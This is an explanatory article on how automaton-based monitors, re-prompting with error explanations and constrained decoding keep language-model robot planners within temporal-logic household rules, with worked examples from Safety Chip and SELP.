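# Re-prompting monitors and decoding-time enforcement for language-model robot planners

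## What is a language-model robot planner, and what rules is it meant to obey?

A language-model robot planner uses a large language model to turn an instruction in ordinary English into a sequence of named robot actions, such as "walk to kitchen" or "open fridge". Planners that predate language models work from a formal description of the task, which someone has to write correctly beforehand. A language model can start from the English, and *SLoSa* (2026), a paper on small planners for robots with little memory and power, treats this as the strength that complements the older methods. The resulting sequence may break the rules of the building where the robot works.

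Suppose a robot is told to "go to toilet" in a home where it must enter the living room before the bathroom. In a worked example from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman et al., 2023), the model's first action is "walk to bathroom", which fits the instruction but breaks the rule. The paper corrects this by re-prompting, in which a separate program, the monitor, rejects the action and calls the model again with a message about the broken rule added to its prompt. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong et al., accepted for ICRA 2025) instead uses constrained decoding, in which a program sets the probability of the forbidden action to zero during text generation, so the model has to produce a different one.

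### The planning loop

Most of these planners descend from SayCan, a Google system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues ran on a mobile robot in a real kitchen (*Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, 2022). SayCan has a fixed list of skills, each a short routine with a text label such as "pick up the sponge". The language model scores each label by how likely it is to be the next step of the task. A separately trained function estimates the chance that each skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The system multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill's label to the prompt and scores the whole list again, repeating until the highest-scoring label is "done".

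The planner that Yang and colleagues built keeps this loop but has the model write its next action instead of scoring a list. Its prompt opens with a request for a household plan, one action at a time. It then lists the eleven permitted actions, such as walking, grabbing, opening things and switching them on or off, and the names of the four rooms. For tasks that involve handling things, the prompt also lists the objects in the home, 105 on average. It ends with one solved example and the new instruction.

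The model writes a line such as "walk to living room", and the program matches it to a command the robot can execute. In VirtualHome, the household simulator that much of this research uses, commands have a fixed format, and *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) pairs that line with `[WALK] <living_room> (1)`. The program then appends the action to the prompt, so the model's next line depends on everything it has written so far. The loop repeats until the model writes DONE.

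Some planners, such as Code as Policies, have the model write a whole program for the robot at once. Yang and colleagues, who used Code as Policies as a comparison, found it hard to combine with a monitor that sends back objections. Re-prompting and decoding-time enforcement both work most naturally on a planner that commits to one action at a time.

SayCan picks actions that are useful for the task and feasible for the robot, and walking to the bathroom meets both criteria. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) makes the same criticism of this whole line of planners, that an action can be relevant and feasible without being safe.

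### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software around the model converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. To choose a token, greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) gives a small example in which sampling usually picks the top token and occasionally picks others.

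Wu and colleagues give the example of a planner that has just written "Goto" and must now name a place. The model gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, landmark B 0.19 and landmark D 0.04, but the user has forbidden landmark A until the robot has visited landmark B. Sampling will break the rule three times in four, and greedy decoding will break it every time. Lowering the temperature, a common way to make a model more predictable, makes a violation more likely. If those probabilities came from a temperature of 1, halving it would square each of them before rescaling and raise landmark A's to about 0.94.

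A decoder can change the probabilities before a token is chosen. In an operation called masking, it can set the probability of landmark A to zero and rescale the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the one condition, which is that at least one permitted token must still have a nonzero probability. This example is simplified because it treats a place name as a single token. Real names often span several tokens, and a rule applies to a complete action, so the decoder has to relate individual tokens to complete actions.

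A simpler approach is to write the rules into the prompt and leave the decoder unchanged. This helps because the prompt changes the logits. But softmax never returns exactly zero, so a forbidden action keeps some probability however firmly the prompt bans it, and it may still be the most probable action. Ahn and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when examples in the prompt did not reliably limit a model's output to skills the robot had. Newer models do much better but still break rules. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about one in ten valid plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in the prompt. Enforcement requires something outside the model that can check an action and block it, so the rule must be in a form that a program can evaluate.

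### Writing a rule as a formula

The smallest unit of such a rule is a proposition, a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment. Yang and colleagues build theirs from seven templates: `agent_at`, `is_switchedon`, `is_open`, `is_grabbed`, `is_touched`, `is_on` and `is_in`. Filling in a template gives a proposition such as `agent_at(kitchen)` or `is_in(salmon, fridge)`. The set of true propositions changes as the robot works, and the robot's history is the sequence of these sets, one for each moment.

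Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about such sequences. It adds operators for time to the ordinary logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"). Five of these time operators cover the household rules in this literature.

| Operator | When it holds | Household rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p (globally) | p is true now and at every later moment | Never pick up the phone | G ¬is_grabbed(phone) |
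| F p (finally) | p is true now or at some later moment | If you have put the book on the bookshelf, go to the television | G (is_on(book, bookshelf) → F agent_at(television)) |
| X p (next) | p is true at the next moment | If the stove is on, put the saucepan on it right after | G (is_switchedon(stove) → X is_on(saucepan, stove)) |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that | An unplugged toaster stays off until someone plugs it in again | G (unplugged(toaster) → (off(toaster) U plugged_in(toaster))) |
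| p W q (weak until) | Like until, but q may never become true, in which case p stays true forever | Enter the living room before the bathroom | ¬agent_at(bathroom) W agent_at(living_room) |

The stove and toaster rules follow templates by Zhan and colleagues, and the other three come from Yang and colleagues. Only the operators X and U are basic, and the rest are shorthand. F q means "true U q", G p means ¬F ¬p, and p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p, where ∨ is "or". A robot usually has several rules at once, which Yang and colleagues join with ∧ into one formula.

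The English word "before" can mean either U or W, so the difference is easy to miss. A robot that spends all day in the kitchen satisfies the bathroom rule under W but breaks it under U, because U also requires the visit to the living room to happen. Yang and colleagues mostly translate "before" with W, but one of their illustrations uses U for "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". Read strictly, that formula requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge even if it never needs to pick up pie. Wu and colleagues also use U, for a drone that must not visit a black room before an orange one. This causes no problem because the task already sends the drone to both rooms.

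X refers to the next moment, which depends on how finely time is divided. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes several conventions: a new moment can begin whenever a proposition changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell of a map, or after a fixed interval. Yang and colleagues track propositions during actions as well as after them, so a single "walk to bedside table" can take up several moments. A rule that something must happen "right after" can then require it while the robot is still walking.

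### Prohibitions and duties

Some household rules prohibit an action, while others require one later. A robot violates "never pick up the phone" as soon as it picks up the phone, and no later action can repair the violation. Opening the fridge doesn't violate "if you open the fridge, close it later", but it does create a duty to close the door. The robot can take fifty other actions first without violating the rule, provided that it could still go back and close the door.

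The monitor therefore has to check prohibitions and duties differently. For a prohibition, it rejects any proposed action that would break the rule. For a duty, the action to reject is usually DONE, because a duty that is still unmet when the plan ends has been violated. LTL's standard definitions don't cover this case directly, since they assume an infinite sequence, in which there is always a later step.

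Yang and colleagues show this with a robot that must deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. After nine accepted actions the book is on the shelf, and the model writes DONE. The monitor rejects this because, once the book is there, the rules also require the robot to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. Seven actions later the model tries to stop again. The monitor rejects this too, because the robot has been in the hallway and must therefore visit the statue. None of the planned actions mentions the hallway, but the robot passed through it on the way to somewhere else. The final plan has seventeen actions, whereas the model would have stopped at nine.

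Refusing DONE does not determine what the robot should do next. Many actions may be permitted, but few of them bring the robot closer to the television.

Some prohibitions are conditional. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) gives the example "never touch a person while holding a knife", which allows either action on its own. Zhan and colleagues found that most of the unsafe plans in their tests broke rules of this type. Other prohibitions depend on what the robot has already done. The bathroom ban ends once the robot has been in the living room, and the rule "you can visit hallway at most three times" forbids any visit after the third. To apply either rule, the monitor needs a record of past events, which the automaton keeps.

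Rules with X have features of both types. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a drone that has visited the black room must go to the cyan room or the white room in the next step. This is written as a duty, but it works as a one-step ban on every other destination, so a monitor can enforce it by rejecting actions and doesn't need to wait for DONE.

Computer scientists use "safety property" only for prohibitions, and call a duty with no deadline a "liveness property". Robot-planning researchers tend to call all of these rules "safety rules" in their papers, so they count a plan that leaves the fridge open as unsafe.

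### Where these rules stop

All of this governs which named actions the robot takes and in what order. In SayCan, the language model selects "pick up the can", and a separately trained controller decides how to position the arm, when to close the gripper and where to drive the base. A rule about named actions does not constrain how the controller carries them out.

Zhan and colleagues describe a simulated task in which the plan has the robot pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. The actions seem safe as a list, but the robot hits something while opening the cabinet with the bottle in its hand. Reversing the two actions may not help, because the open cabinet may then block the way to the bottle. They also set 20 tasks that involved carrying a lit candle, with a rule that it must never come within half a meter of anything flammable. None of the 100 attempts with GPT-5 as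 the planner both finished the task and kept the rule. In the attempt they describe in detail, the controller chose a route that took the candle past a towel, which no action in the plan had mentioned.

Engineers usually deal with collisions and forces in other layers of the robot. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) divide safety measures into those that act on the plan, those that shape the controller's proposed movements, and those that monitor the robot as it moves. They warn that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movement. Rules about distance often use a different language, signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces true-or-false propositions with measured quantities and can attach time limits. STL also gives each rule a score, so a robot that strays ten centimeters too close to a person scores worse than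 one that strays one centimeter too close.

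## How does an automaton decide whether the next action is allowed?

An automaton records only the parts of the robot's history that affect what the robot may or must do. For the rule "enter the living room before the bathroom", it records whether the robot has been in the living room yet, but not when or how often. Each state stands for all the histories that leave the robot with the same permissions and duties, so the monitor can keep track of the past without storing the whole history and re-evaluating every rule each time.

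Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both check actions in this way:

1. Join all the rules with ∧ into one formula.
2. Compile the formula into an automaton and start in its initial state.
3. When the model proposes an action, predict which propositions the action will make true.
4. Follow the transition for that set of propositions to a new state.
5. If no path leads from the new state to an accepting state, reject the action and return to the previous state. Otherwise stay in the new state.

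Joining and compiling happen once for each set of rules, and the remaining steps happen for every proposal. Re-prompting and constrained decoding differ only in what they do after a rejection.

### The parts of the automaton

A deterministic automaton has five parts, usually written $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$:

- $Q$ is a finite set of states, and $q_0$ is the one it starts in.
- $\Sigma$ is the alphabet. Each "letter" is a set of propositions that are true at one moment, so $n$ propositions give $2^n$ letters.
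- $\delta$ is the transition function, which takes a state and a letter and returns the next state.
- $F$ is the set of accepting states. If the plan ends in one of them, the robot has kept every rule.

A dead state is one from which no sequence of letters leads to $F$. A program can find all the dead states before the robot starts. It marks the accepting states, then repeatedly marks every state with a transition into a marked one until there are no new states to mark. Any state still unmarked is dead.

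The automaton reads propositions, while the planner writes actions, so the monitor needs a transition model to connect them. Wu and colleagues write this as two functions. $T(s, a)$ gives the physical situation that results from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $L(s)$ lists the propositions that are true in situation $s$. If the automaton is in state $q$, the check on a proposed action is

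$$s' = T(s,a), \qquad q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \qquad \text{reject } a \text{ if } q' \text{ is dead.}$$

The prediction is trivial for a drone flying between rooms, because "Goto B" makes the proposition B true. The decoder that Wu and colleagues built therefore feeds the proposed action directly to the automaton. The effects of household actions are harder to predict. Grabbing a book makes `is_grabbed(book)` true and may make `is_on(book, office_table)` false. Yang and colleagues took the locations and states of objects from the simulator. They say their monitor can detect every violation in advance only if its transition model is perfect.

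### Two rules and four states

Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen under two rules, "living room before bathroom" and "bedroom before living room". Shortening the propositions to room names, the joined formula is

$$(\neg \text{bathroom} \; W \; \text{living}) \wedge (\neg \text{living} \; W \; \text{bedroom}).$$

Its three propositions give eight letters, but only four occur because the robot can be in only one room at a time. The table shows where each of the four leads.

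| Current state | Robot in kitchen | Robot in bedroom | Robot in living room | Robot in bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither visited (initial) | Neither visited | Bedroom visited | Dead | Dead |
| Bedroom visited | Bedroom visited | Bedroom visited | Both visited | Dead |
| Both visited | Both visited | Both visited | Both visited | Both visited |
| Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |

All the states except "dead" are accepting. The automaton has no state for "living room visited, bedroom not", because a robot with that history has already broken a rule. It also doesn't record visits to the bathroom, since neither rule depends on them once the robot is allowed in.

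In the "go to toilet" example from Yang and colleagues, which has these two rules, the model first proposes "walk to bathroom". This action would take the automaton from "neither visited" to the dead state, so the monitor rejects it and the automaton stays where it was. The model then proposes "walk to living room", which satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, so the monitor rejects that too. "Walk to bedroom" leads to "bedroom visited", and the monitor accepts it. The monitor would still reject the bathroom at this point, but the model proposes the living room, which leads to "both visited". From then on, the rules allow every room.

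"Neither visited" is accepting because W doesn't require the visits to happen. If the rules used U instead, the transitions in the table would stay the same, but only "both visited" would be accepting. The monitor would reject DONE until the robot had been in both rooms.

### An open fridge

The rule "if you open the fridge, close it later" is written in LTL as G (is_open(fridge) → F ¬is_open(fridge)). If this rule is added, the automaton has to record whether the fridge is open, so each of the three live states splits into an "open" version and a "closed" version, giving seven states including the dead state.

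The "open" states are not accepting, but they aren't dead either, because closing the fridge leads to an accepting state. Suppose the robot opens the fridge and the model then writes "walk to bedroom". The monitor allows the walk because the new state, "bedroom visited, fridge open", still has a path to an accepting state. If the model writes DONE instead, the plan would end in a non-accepting state, with no chance to close the fridge later.

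Yang and colleagues therefore use two tests. An ordinary action passes if the automaton can still reach an accepting state after it. DONE passes only if the automaton is already in an accepting state.

### Plans that end

Standard LTL describes runs that never end, and the usual automaton for it is a Büchi automaton. *MT* (2021), a paper on route planning for groups of robots, defines a run as accepted if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A household plan with seventeen actions would always fail this test because it is finite.

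Applying the formulas to finite sequences also changes what some of them mean. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) worked through several cases in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. G F p normally means p becomes true again and again forever, but on a finite sequence it means only that p is true at the last moment. An instruction to keep returning to the kitchen would become an instruction to finish there. The fridge rule is logically equivalent to G F ¬is_open(fridge), so on a finite plan it requires the fridge to be closed at the end, as the householder wanted.

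The LTL operator X can make a rule stricter than intended at the end of a plan. X p requires a next moment in which p is true, so it is always false at the plan's last moment. For example, the rule "if the stove is on, put the saucepan on it right after" forbids any plan from ending with the stove on, even if the saucepan is already in place. Finite-sequence versions of LTL also offer "weak next", which is automatically true at the last moment, and whoever writes the rule has to choose between the two operators.

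Wu and colleagues handle finite plans by using co-safe LTL, a class of formulas that a finite sequence can satisfy regardless of what follows. "Visit the orange room" is co-safe because no later action can undo the visit. They require only that the run reach an accepting state at some point, which is enough for such formulas. This condition is too weak for the fridge rule. The automaton for that rule starts in an accepting state, so a plan that opened the fridge and left it open would pass. Some of their own drone rules have the same problem, such as the one that bans the black and orange rooms after a visit to the blue room. To enforce rules like these, a monitor has to check the state in which the plan ends.

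Compiling the rules as finite-sequence formulas from the start avoids the problem. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives a direct translation into ordinary finite automata, without constructing a Büchi automaton. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies finite-sequence rules to language models that operate software tools. During a session, its monitor lets a duty stay pending and blocks only calls that would permanently violate a rule. A duty still pending when the session ends counts as a failure.

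### What the monitor can conclude early

A runtime monitor usually checks a system as it runs and raises an alarm when something goes wrong, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe. Its verdict is often inconclusive because it has seen only part of the run. The same is true of a robot planner's monitor, although it checks predictions and can block an action before the robot carries it out.

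Early work on such monitors used three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart pointed out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* that on a system that runs forever, the verdict on a rule such as "every request is eventually granted" is always inconclusive, because no finite observation can settle it. They split "inconclusive" into "possibly true", when no request is waiting, and "possibly false", when one is. The fridge rule has the same form, and the monitor needs this distinction to decide whether to allow DONE.

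For finite plans, *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to determine all four verdicts from the automaton.

| Verdict | Current state of the automaton | Example | Is DONE allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied for good | Accepting, and so is every state reachable from it | Both rooms visited, with no fridge rule | Yes |
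| Satisfied for now | Accepting, but some reachable state is not | Neither room visited | Yes |
| Violated for now | Not accepting, but some reachable state is | Fridge open | No |
| Violated for good | Not accepting, and neither is any reachable state | Bathroom entered first | No |

The monitor could stop checking once the rules are permanently satisfied. This never happens while the fridge rule is in force, because the robot can always open the fridge again.

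A set of rules can be violated for good before any single rule is. Suppose one rule says "if you have been in the hallway, visit the statue later" and another says "never visit the statue". When the robot enters the hallway, the first rule is violated only for now, and the second is still satisfied, so separate monitors for the two rules would both allow the step. But no continuation can satisfy both rules, so entering the hallway puts the automaton for the joined formula in a dead state, and its monitor rejects the step. This is the main reason to join the rules before compiling them. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues also let the designer state which rule should prevail when two conflict.

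Joining the rules into a single large automaton makes it hard to recover the verdict on each one, as Winkler and colleagues note. This is a drawback when the planner must identify which rule it broke.

### Rewriting the formula instead

A monitor can also do without an automaton. In a method called progression, it rewrites the formula after each moment, leaving only what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. For a formula p W q, the rewriting works as follows:

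- If q is true now, the formula becomes "true".
- If q is false and p is true, the formula stays as it is.
- If both are false, the formula becomes "false".

For the two room rules, progression leaves the formula unchanged after a moment in the kitchen. A moment in the bedroom satisfies the second rule and leaves ¬bathroom W living. A moment in the living room after that leaves "true", while going straight from the kitchen to the bathroom leaves "false". Counting the original formula, there are four possible remainders, and each corresponds to one of the four states in the table. Progression computes these states only as the robot reaches them, whereas compilation computes them all beforehand.

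A remainder can be impossible to satisfy even if it has not simplified to "false". After the hallway visit, the two statue rules leave a formula that both requires and forbids a visit to the statue. The monitor needs a separate satisfiability check to detect this. In experiments by Winkler and colleagues, these checks took 62% of the running time on average.

Compilation has worse theoretical complexity than progression, since the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,637 pairs of a rule set and an event sequence, with the rules mined from the logs of real business processes. With a limit of three minutes per pair, the automaton method finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. Nearly all the automaton failures happened during construction. When both methods finished, automata were typically faster,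 and they took about half as long on a second benchmark, whose formulas came from a contest for tools that build systems automatically from logical specifications. A combined method, which started with progression and switched to the automaton once a parallel process had built it, finished 3,577 of the 3,637 pairs.

The gap was wider for rules that compare numbers, such as "x must rise at every step". Progression finished 32 of 36 such problems, and automata finished 19. No method can succeed on all rules of this kind, because the general problem is undecidable.

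For a home whose rules rarely change, compiling is attractive, because the monitor can reuse one automaton for every task. In the system by Wu and colleagues, the rules arrive with each command, so it has to compile a new automaton each time. They report the average sizes for their two datasets:

| Dataset | States | Transitions | Transitions per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 354.0 | 21,191.5 | about 60 |
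| Tabletop manipulation | 338.2 | 26,321.6 | about 78 |

These tasks have only one to five constraints each, but much of the automata's size comes from the task itself, which Wu and colleagues compile together with the constraints. If a drone must visit seven places in any order, the automaton has to record which places it has already visited, and that alone takes 2⁷ = 128 states. Rules about order and counting add more states. "You can visit hallway at most three times" needs eight states by itself, because the automaton must also record whether the robot is still in the hallway. Otherwise, a long stay would count as several visits.

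The automaton probably has so many transitions because it is built with little information about the building. A drone in a twelve-room building is either in one of the rooms or in none, so a deterministic automaton would need at most thirteen transitions from each state. An average of 60 suggests that most of them cover combinations that cannot occur, such as being in two rooms at once. These extra transitions take up memory and compilation time but have little effect during planning, because the monitor looks up only the transitions it needs.

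### Moments between actions

So far each action has produced one letter, but a long walk can produce several. In the book-delivery task from Yang and colleagues, the second accepted action is "walk to bedside table". Their record of it has seven entries: four for the bookshelf, lamp, hallway and bedside table, in that order, and three for the moments between one place and the next, when the robot is at none of them.

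The automaton reads all seven entries, which trigger several of the rules. Passing the lamp requires the robot to visit the television. Passing through the hallway requires it to visit the statue and the television, and uses one of the three permitted hallway visits. If the monitor had checked only where the walk ended, it would have missed all of this and later accepted DONE too early. It would also have allowed the walk under a rule that banned the hallway altogether.

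The same test works when the automaton also processes the intermediate moments of a walk. No transition leads from a dead state back to a live one, so if any moment permanently violates a rule, the automaton will still be in a dead state at the end. But the transition model has to predict the robot's route as well as its destination. The navigation software chooses that route, and it doesn't take the rules into account unless someone has programmed them into it.

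### Paths that the robot cannot follow

A state is live if some sequence of letters leads from it to an accepting state. For this test, neither Yang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues require that the robot be able to produce that sequence.

Suppose the only way to the bedroom is through the living room. In the four-state automaton, arriving in the bedroom from the "neither visited" state leads to a live state. But the robot must first pass through the living room, which leads to the dead state. A monitor that tracks the whole walk will therefore reject "walk to bedroom", along with "walk to living room" and "walk to bathroom". The robot breaks no rule, but it can't finish the task, and the automaton doesn't show why.

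With a duty, the same gap can lead to a violation. Suppose we add the rule "if you have picked up the mail, go to the bedroom later". When the robot in the kitchen picks up the mail, the automaton moves to a state that is not accepting but looks live, since going to the bedroom would fulfill the duty. The monitor allows the action because it can't detect that picking up the mail makes a violation inevitable. Afterward, the robot can't stop without breaking the mail rule or reach the bedroom without breaking the living-room rule.

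Winkler and colleagues describe a numerical version of this problem. Their rule requires x to rise at every step and to equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, x can never equal 2 because it can only rise, but the automaton still has a path on which x equals 2 later. Checking reachability in the automaton therefore gives "violated for now" when the correct verdict is "violated for good".

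The standard remedy is to combine the automaton with a model of the robot. *MT* builds a product automaton, in which each state pairs a physical situation with an automaton state, and a transition exists only if the robot can make the move and the automaton has a matching transition. In the product, the kitchen with the mail in hand is a dead end. *Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control of multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2023) calls such states "trap states". Its controller considers a robot's distance from both trap states and obstacles, with an adjustable weight on each. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) applies the same idea to monitoring. It treats a violation as inevitable if no future that fits the system model satisfies the rule, and it keeps checking whether the real system behaves as the model describes.

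For navigation, the product is manageable. Pairing 354 automaton states with twelve rooms gives at most about 4,250 combinations. Manipulation is harder because the situation includes the position of every object. The tabletop tasks have 16 blocks, and if each can be on its rack or in its box, there are 65,536 arrangements. Pairing these with 338 automaton states gives up to 22 million combinations, although many could never occur.

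A robot that has only prohibitions doesn't need the product automaton. It can stop at any time without breaking a rule, so it may get stuck, but it can't be forced into a violation. Stopping can break a duty, however, so a monitor that enforces duties needs a model of where the robot can actually go.

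## How does a monitor get the planner to propose something else?

The simplest response to a forbidden action is to stop the robot. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor can do this with any planner, however the planner works inside. But a robot that stops in the kitchen never reaches the toilet. Safety Chip, the system they built at Brown University and presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, therefore asks the planner for a different action and supplies a reason. It works in a loop:

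1. The planner writes one action, such as "walk to bathroom".
2. The monitor predicts the action's effects and runs them through the automaton. If the action is allowed, the program adds it to the prompt and the planner moves on to the next step.
3. If the action is forbidden, the monitor discards it, and a separate call to a language model produces a short explanation of the violation.
4. The program adds the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner writes a new action for the same step.

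Accepted actions stay in the plan, so the planner has to redo only one step. *EvoPlan* (2026), a more recent robot planner, also keeps the actions that have passed its checks, drops the one that failed, and plans again from the resulting situation.

### The automaton judges and the model explains

Safety Chip uses GPT-4 for both planning and explaining, in separate calls with separate prompts. Yang and colleagues have the automaton decide whether an action is allowed, because they consider language models too prone to fabrication for that decision.

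In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check 500 proposed solutions to graph-coloring puzzles, in which no two linked points may share a color. The model rejected 113 of the 118 correct solutions and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. A robot monitor with those error rates would block nearly every permitted action and still let some violations through. Newer models would do better, but a program that looks up transitions in a table doesn't make this kind of mistake.

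The explanation call gets a much easier job. In the book-delivery task, for example, the planner tried to grab the book before the robot had turned on the coffee machine, which one of the ten rules forbids. Yang and colleagues print the full prompt that GPT-4 received:

| Part of the prompt | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain concisely why the last action breaks the rules |
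| Rules | All ten, in English |
| Accepted actions | Walk to the bookshelf, walk to the bedside table, find the book |
| Truth values during those actions | Ten lines, each marked "Safe" |
| Rejected action | Grab the book |
| Truth values for that action | One line marked "Safe", then one marked "Violated" |

Each line lists twelve propositions, so the prompt contains 144 truth values. Only one value changes between the last two lines, when `is_grabbed(book)` becomes true. The coffee machine has been off throughout. GPT-4 correctly identified the coffee-machine rule as the one the action would break.

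The automaton supplies the label "Violated", so the model only has to work out which rule is involved. The joined automaton can't identify the rule directly.

*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra call. Its system plans assembly work for several robot arms and has a separate automaton for each rule, so a program can look up the broken rule and the events that broke it. In one case, the message contains the rule that a pin must move before a gear and a record showing that the gear would move first. Separate automata miss conflicts between rules, such as the one between the two statue rules in the previous section. A monitor could catch these conflicts by judging with the joined automaton and still use the separate ones to write its messages.

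### Why discarding the action isn't enough

Suppose the monitor discarded "walk to bathroom" and called the planner again with the same prompt. The model would compute the same probabilities as before, so it would probably propose the bathroom again. Yang and colleagues call this discarding step "masking", but it differs from masking in a decoder because it leaves the model's probabilities alone. The explanation changes those probabilities by changing the text that the model conditions on:

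$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{context}, \text{history}) \;\longrightarrow\; P(\text{action} \mid \text{context}, \text{history}, \text{explanation})$$

The context is the task and the rest of the original prompt, and the history is the list of accepted actions.

At temperature zero, the planner always picks the most probable continuation, so it would propose the same rejected action every time if its prompt stayed the same. Yang and colleagues used this setting when they tested Safety Chip on a real robot, so the planner could not have recovered from even one rejection unless its prompt changed.

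The original prompt can also push the planner toward a violation, because it includes a solved example of the same task, under a slightly different name, with no rules in force. The example for the toilet task begins with a walk to the bathroom, and the one for the book delivery begins with a walk to the bedside table. In both cases, the planner's first proposal copies the example's first line, which a rule forbids, so the explanation has to influence the planner more than the example does.

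Safety Chip prompts the planner to obey the safety constraints and to expect an error message if it breaks one, but doesn't list the constraints at the start. Yang and colleagues argue that a long list of rules distracts a model from its task, and that a planner does better when another component handles them. The drawback is that the planner usually learns of a rule by breaking it.

### A correction that breaks another rule

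In the toilet task from the previous section, the monitor first rejects the bathroom. Its error message cites the rule about the living room and the bathroom and ends with "The correct plan would be:", so the planner's next output continues a sentence about a correct plan. The planner writes "walk to living room", which the monitor also rejects.

This breaks the bedroom rule, which the planner had not been given. The prompt for the explanation call listed both rules, but the explanation covered only the one that "walk to bathroom" had broken. A message with both rules might have prevented a rejection.

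The second message gives the bedroom rule and adds that the robot is in the kitchen. The planner then writes five more lines, ending with DONE, and the monitor accepts them all. The planner didn't propose going straight from the bedroom to the bathroom, probably because the first message was still in its prompt. Error messages stay there for the rest of the plan, so they can prevent later violations too.

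### Two attempts to stop early

In the book delivery, the monitor rejects four of the planner's lines, including both early attempts to write DONE:

| Rejected line | Reason in the error message | What the planner wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to bedside table | The robot must go to the bookshelf first | Walk to the bookshelf, walk to the bedside table, find the book |
| Grab book | The coffee machine must be on first | Walk to the coffee machine, touch it, go back for the book, put it on the bookshelf |
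| DONE | The robot must still visit the television and put the mail on the office table | Fetch the mail, put it on the office table, visit the television, return to the starting point |
| DONE | The robot has been in the hallway and must still visit the statue | Walk to the statue |

The planner had the robot touch the coffee machine, although "switch on" was a permitted action. The monitor accepted the second attempt to grab the book, so its transition model must treat touching the machine as switching it on.

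The statue visit was already due at the first DONE, but GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the television and the mail. The prompt for that call includes the rules and the full record of the robot's route.

The incomplete explanation led to one more rejected line and one more explanation call. It didn't cause a violation, because the automaton had kept track of the statue visit.

### How many calls an explanation saves

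Suppose 75% of a planner's proposals are forbidden, as in the landmark example from Wu and colleagues, and each retry is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Each proposal then has a 25% chance of passing, so the planner needs 1/0.25 = 4 proposals on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose that an explanation cuts the share of forbidden proposals to 25% on every retry. The first proposal still fails 75% of the time. When it does, the planner needs another 1/0.75 proposals on average, so the expected total is

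$$1 + 0.75 \times \frac{1}{0.75} = 2.$$

On average, the monitor rejects one of these two proposals, and explaining the rejection takes one call, so the system makes three model calls instead of four.

More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the first proposal is forbidden and $q$ the chance that a later one is, once the planner has an explanation. The average number of model calls is

$$\frac{1}{1-p} \;\text{ without explanations}, \qquad 1 + \frac{2p}{1-q} \;\text{ with them.}$$

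An explanation that needs a second model call reduces the total number of calls only if it more than doubles the chance of an allowed proposal, which is impossible if at least half of the planner's proposals are already allowed. A message that a program writes needs no second call, so it reduces the total whenever it improves that chance at all.

Explanations make a bigger difference to the worst cases. Without them, the chance that five proposals in a row are forbidden is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. With them, it is 0.75 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.3%. This matters because many systems limit the number of attempts. Lim and colleagues, for example, allow five repairs.

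Assuming that retries are independent overstates how well a planner does without explanations. At temperature zero, all the retries are identical. If the planner's first choice is forbidden in 75% of situations, its success rate stays at 25% however many times the monitor calls it.

The two dialogues give a sense of how many calls re-prompting takes. If each line counts as one call, the toilet plan took seven planner calls and two explanation calls to produce four actions. The book delivery took 22 planner calls and four explanation calls to produce 17 actions.

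### Earlier work on actions that fail

Re-prompting began as a way to deal with actions that a robot can't carry out. *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), from the same group at Brown, applied it to failed preconditions. A precondition is something that must be true before an action can work. Grabbing a carton of milk, for instance, requires a free hand. When a precondition fails, the program adds a message to the prompt, and the model suggests a corrective action.

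The physical world enforces preconditions but not household rules. A robot with full hands can't grab the milk, but it can enter the bathroom without first visiting the living room, even if a rule forbids that. Breaking the rule causes no error by itself, so Safety Chip needs a monitor to produce one.

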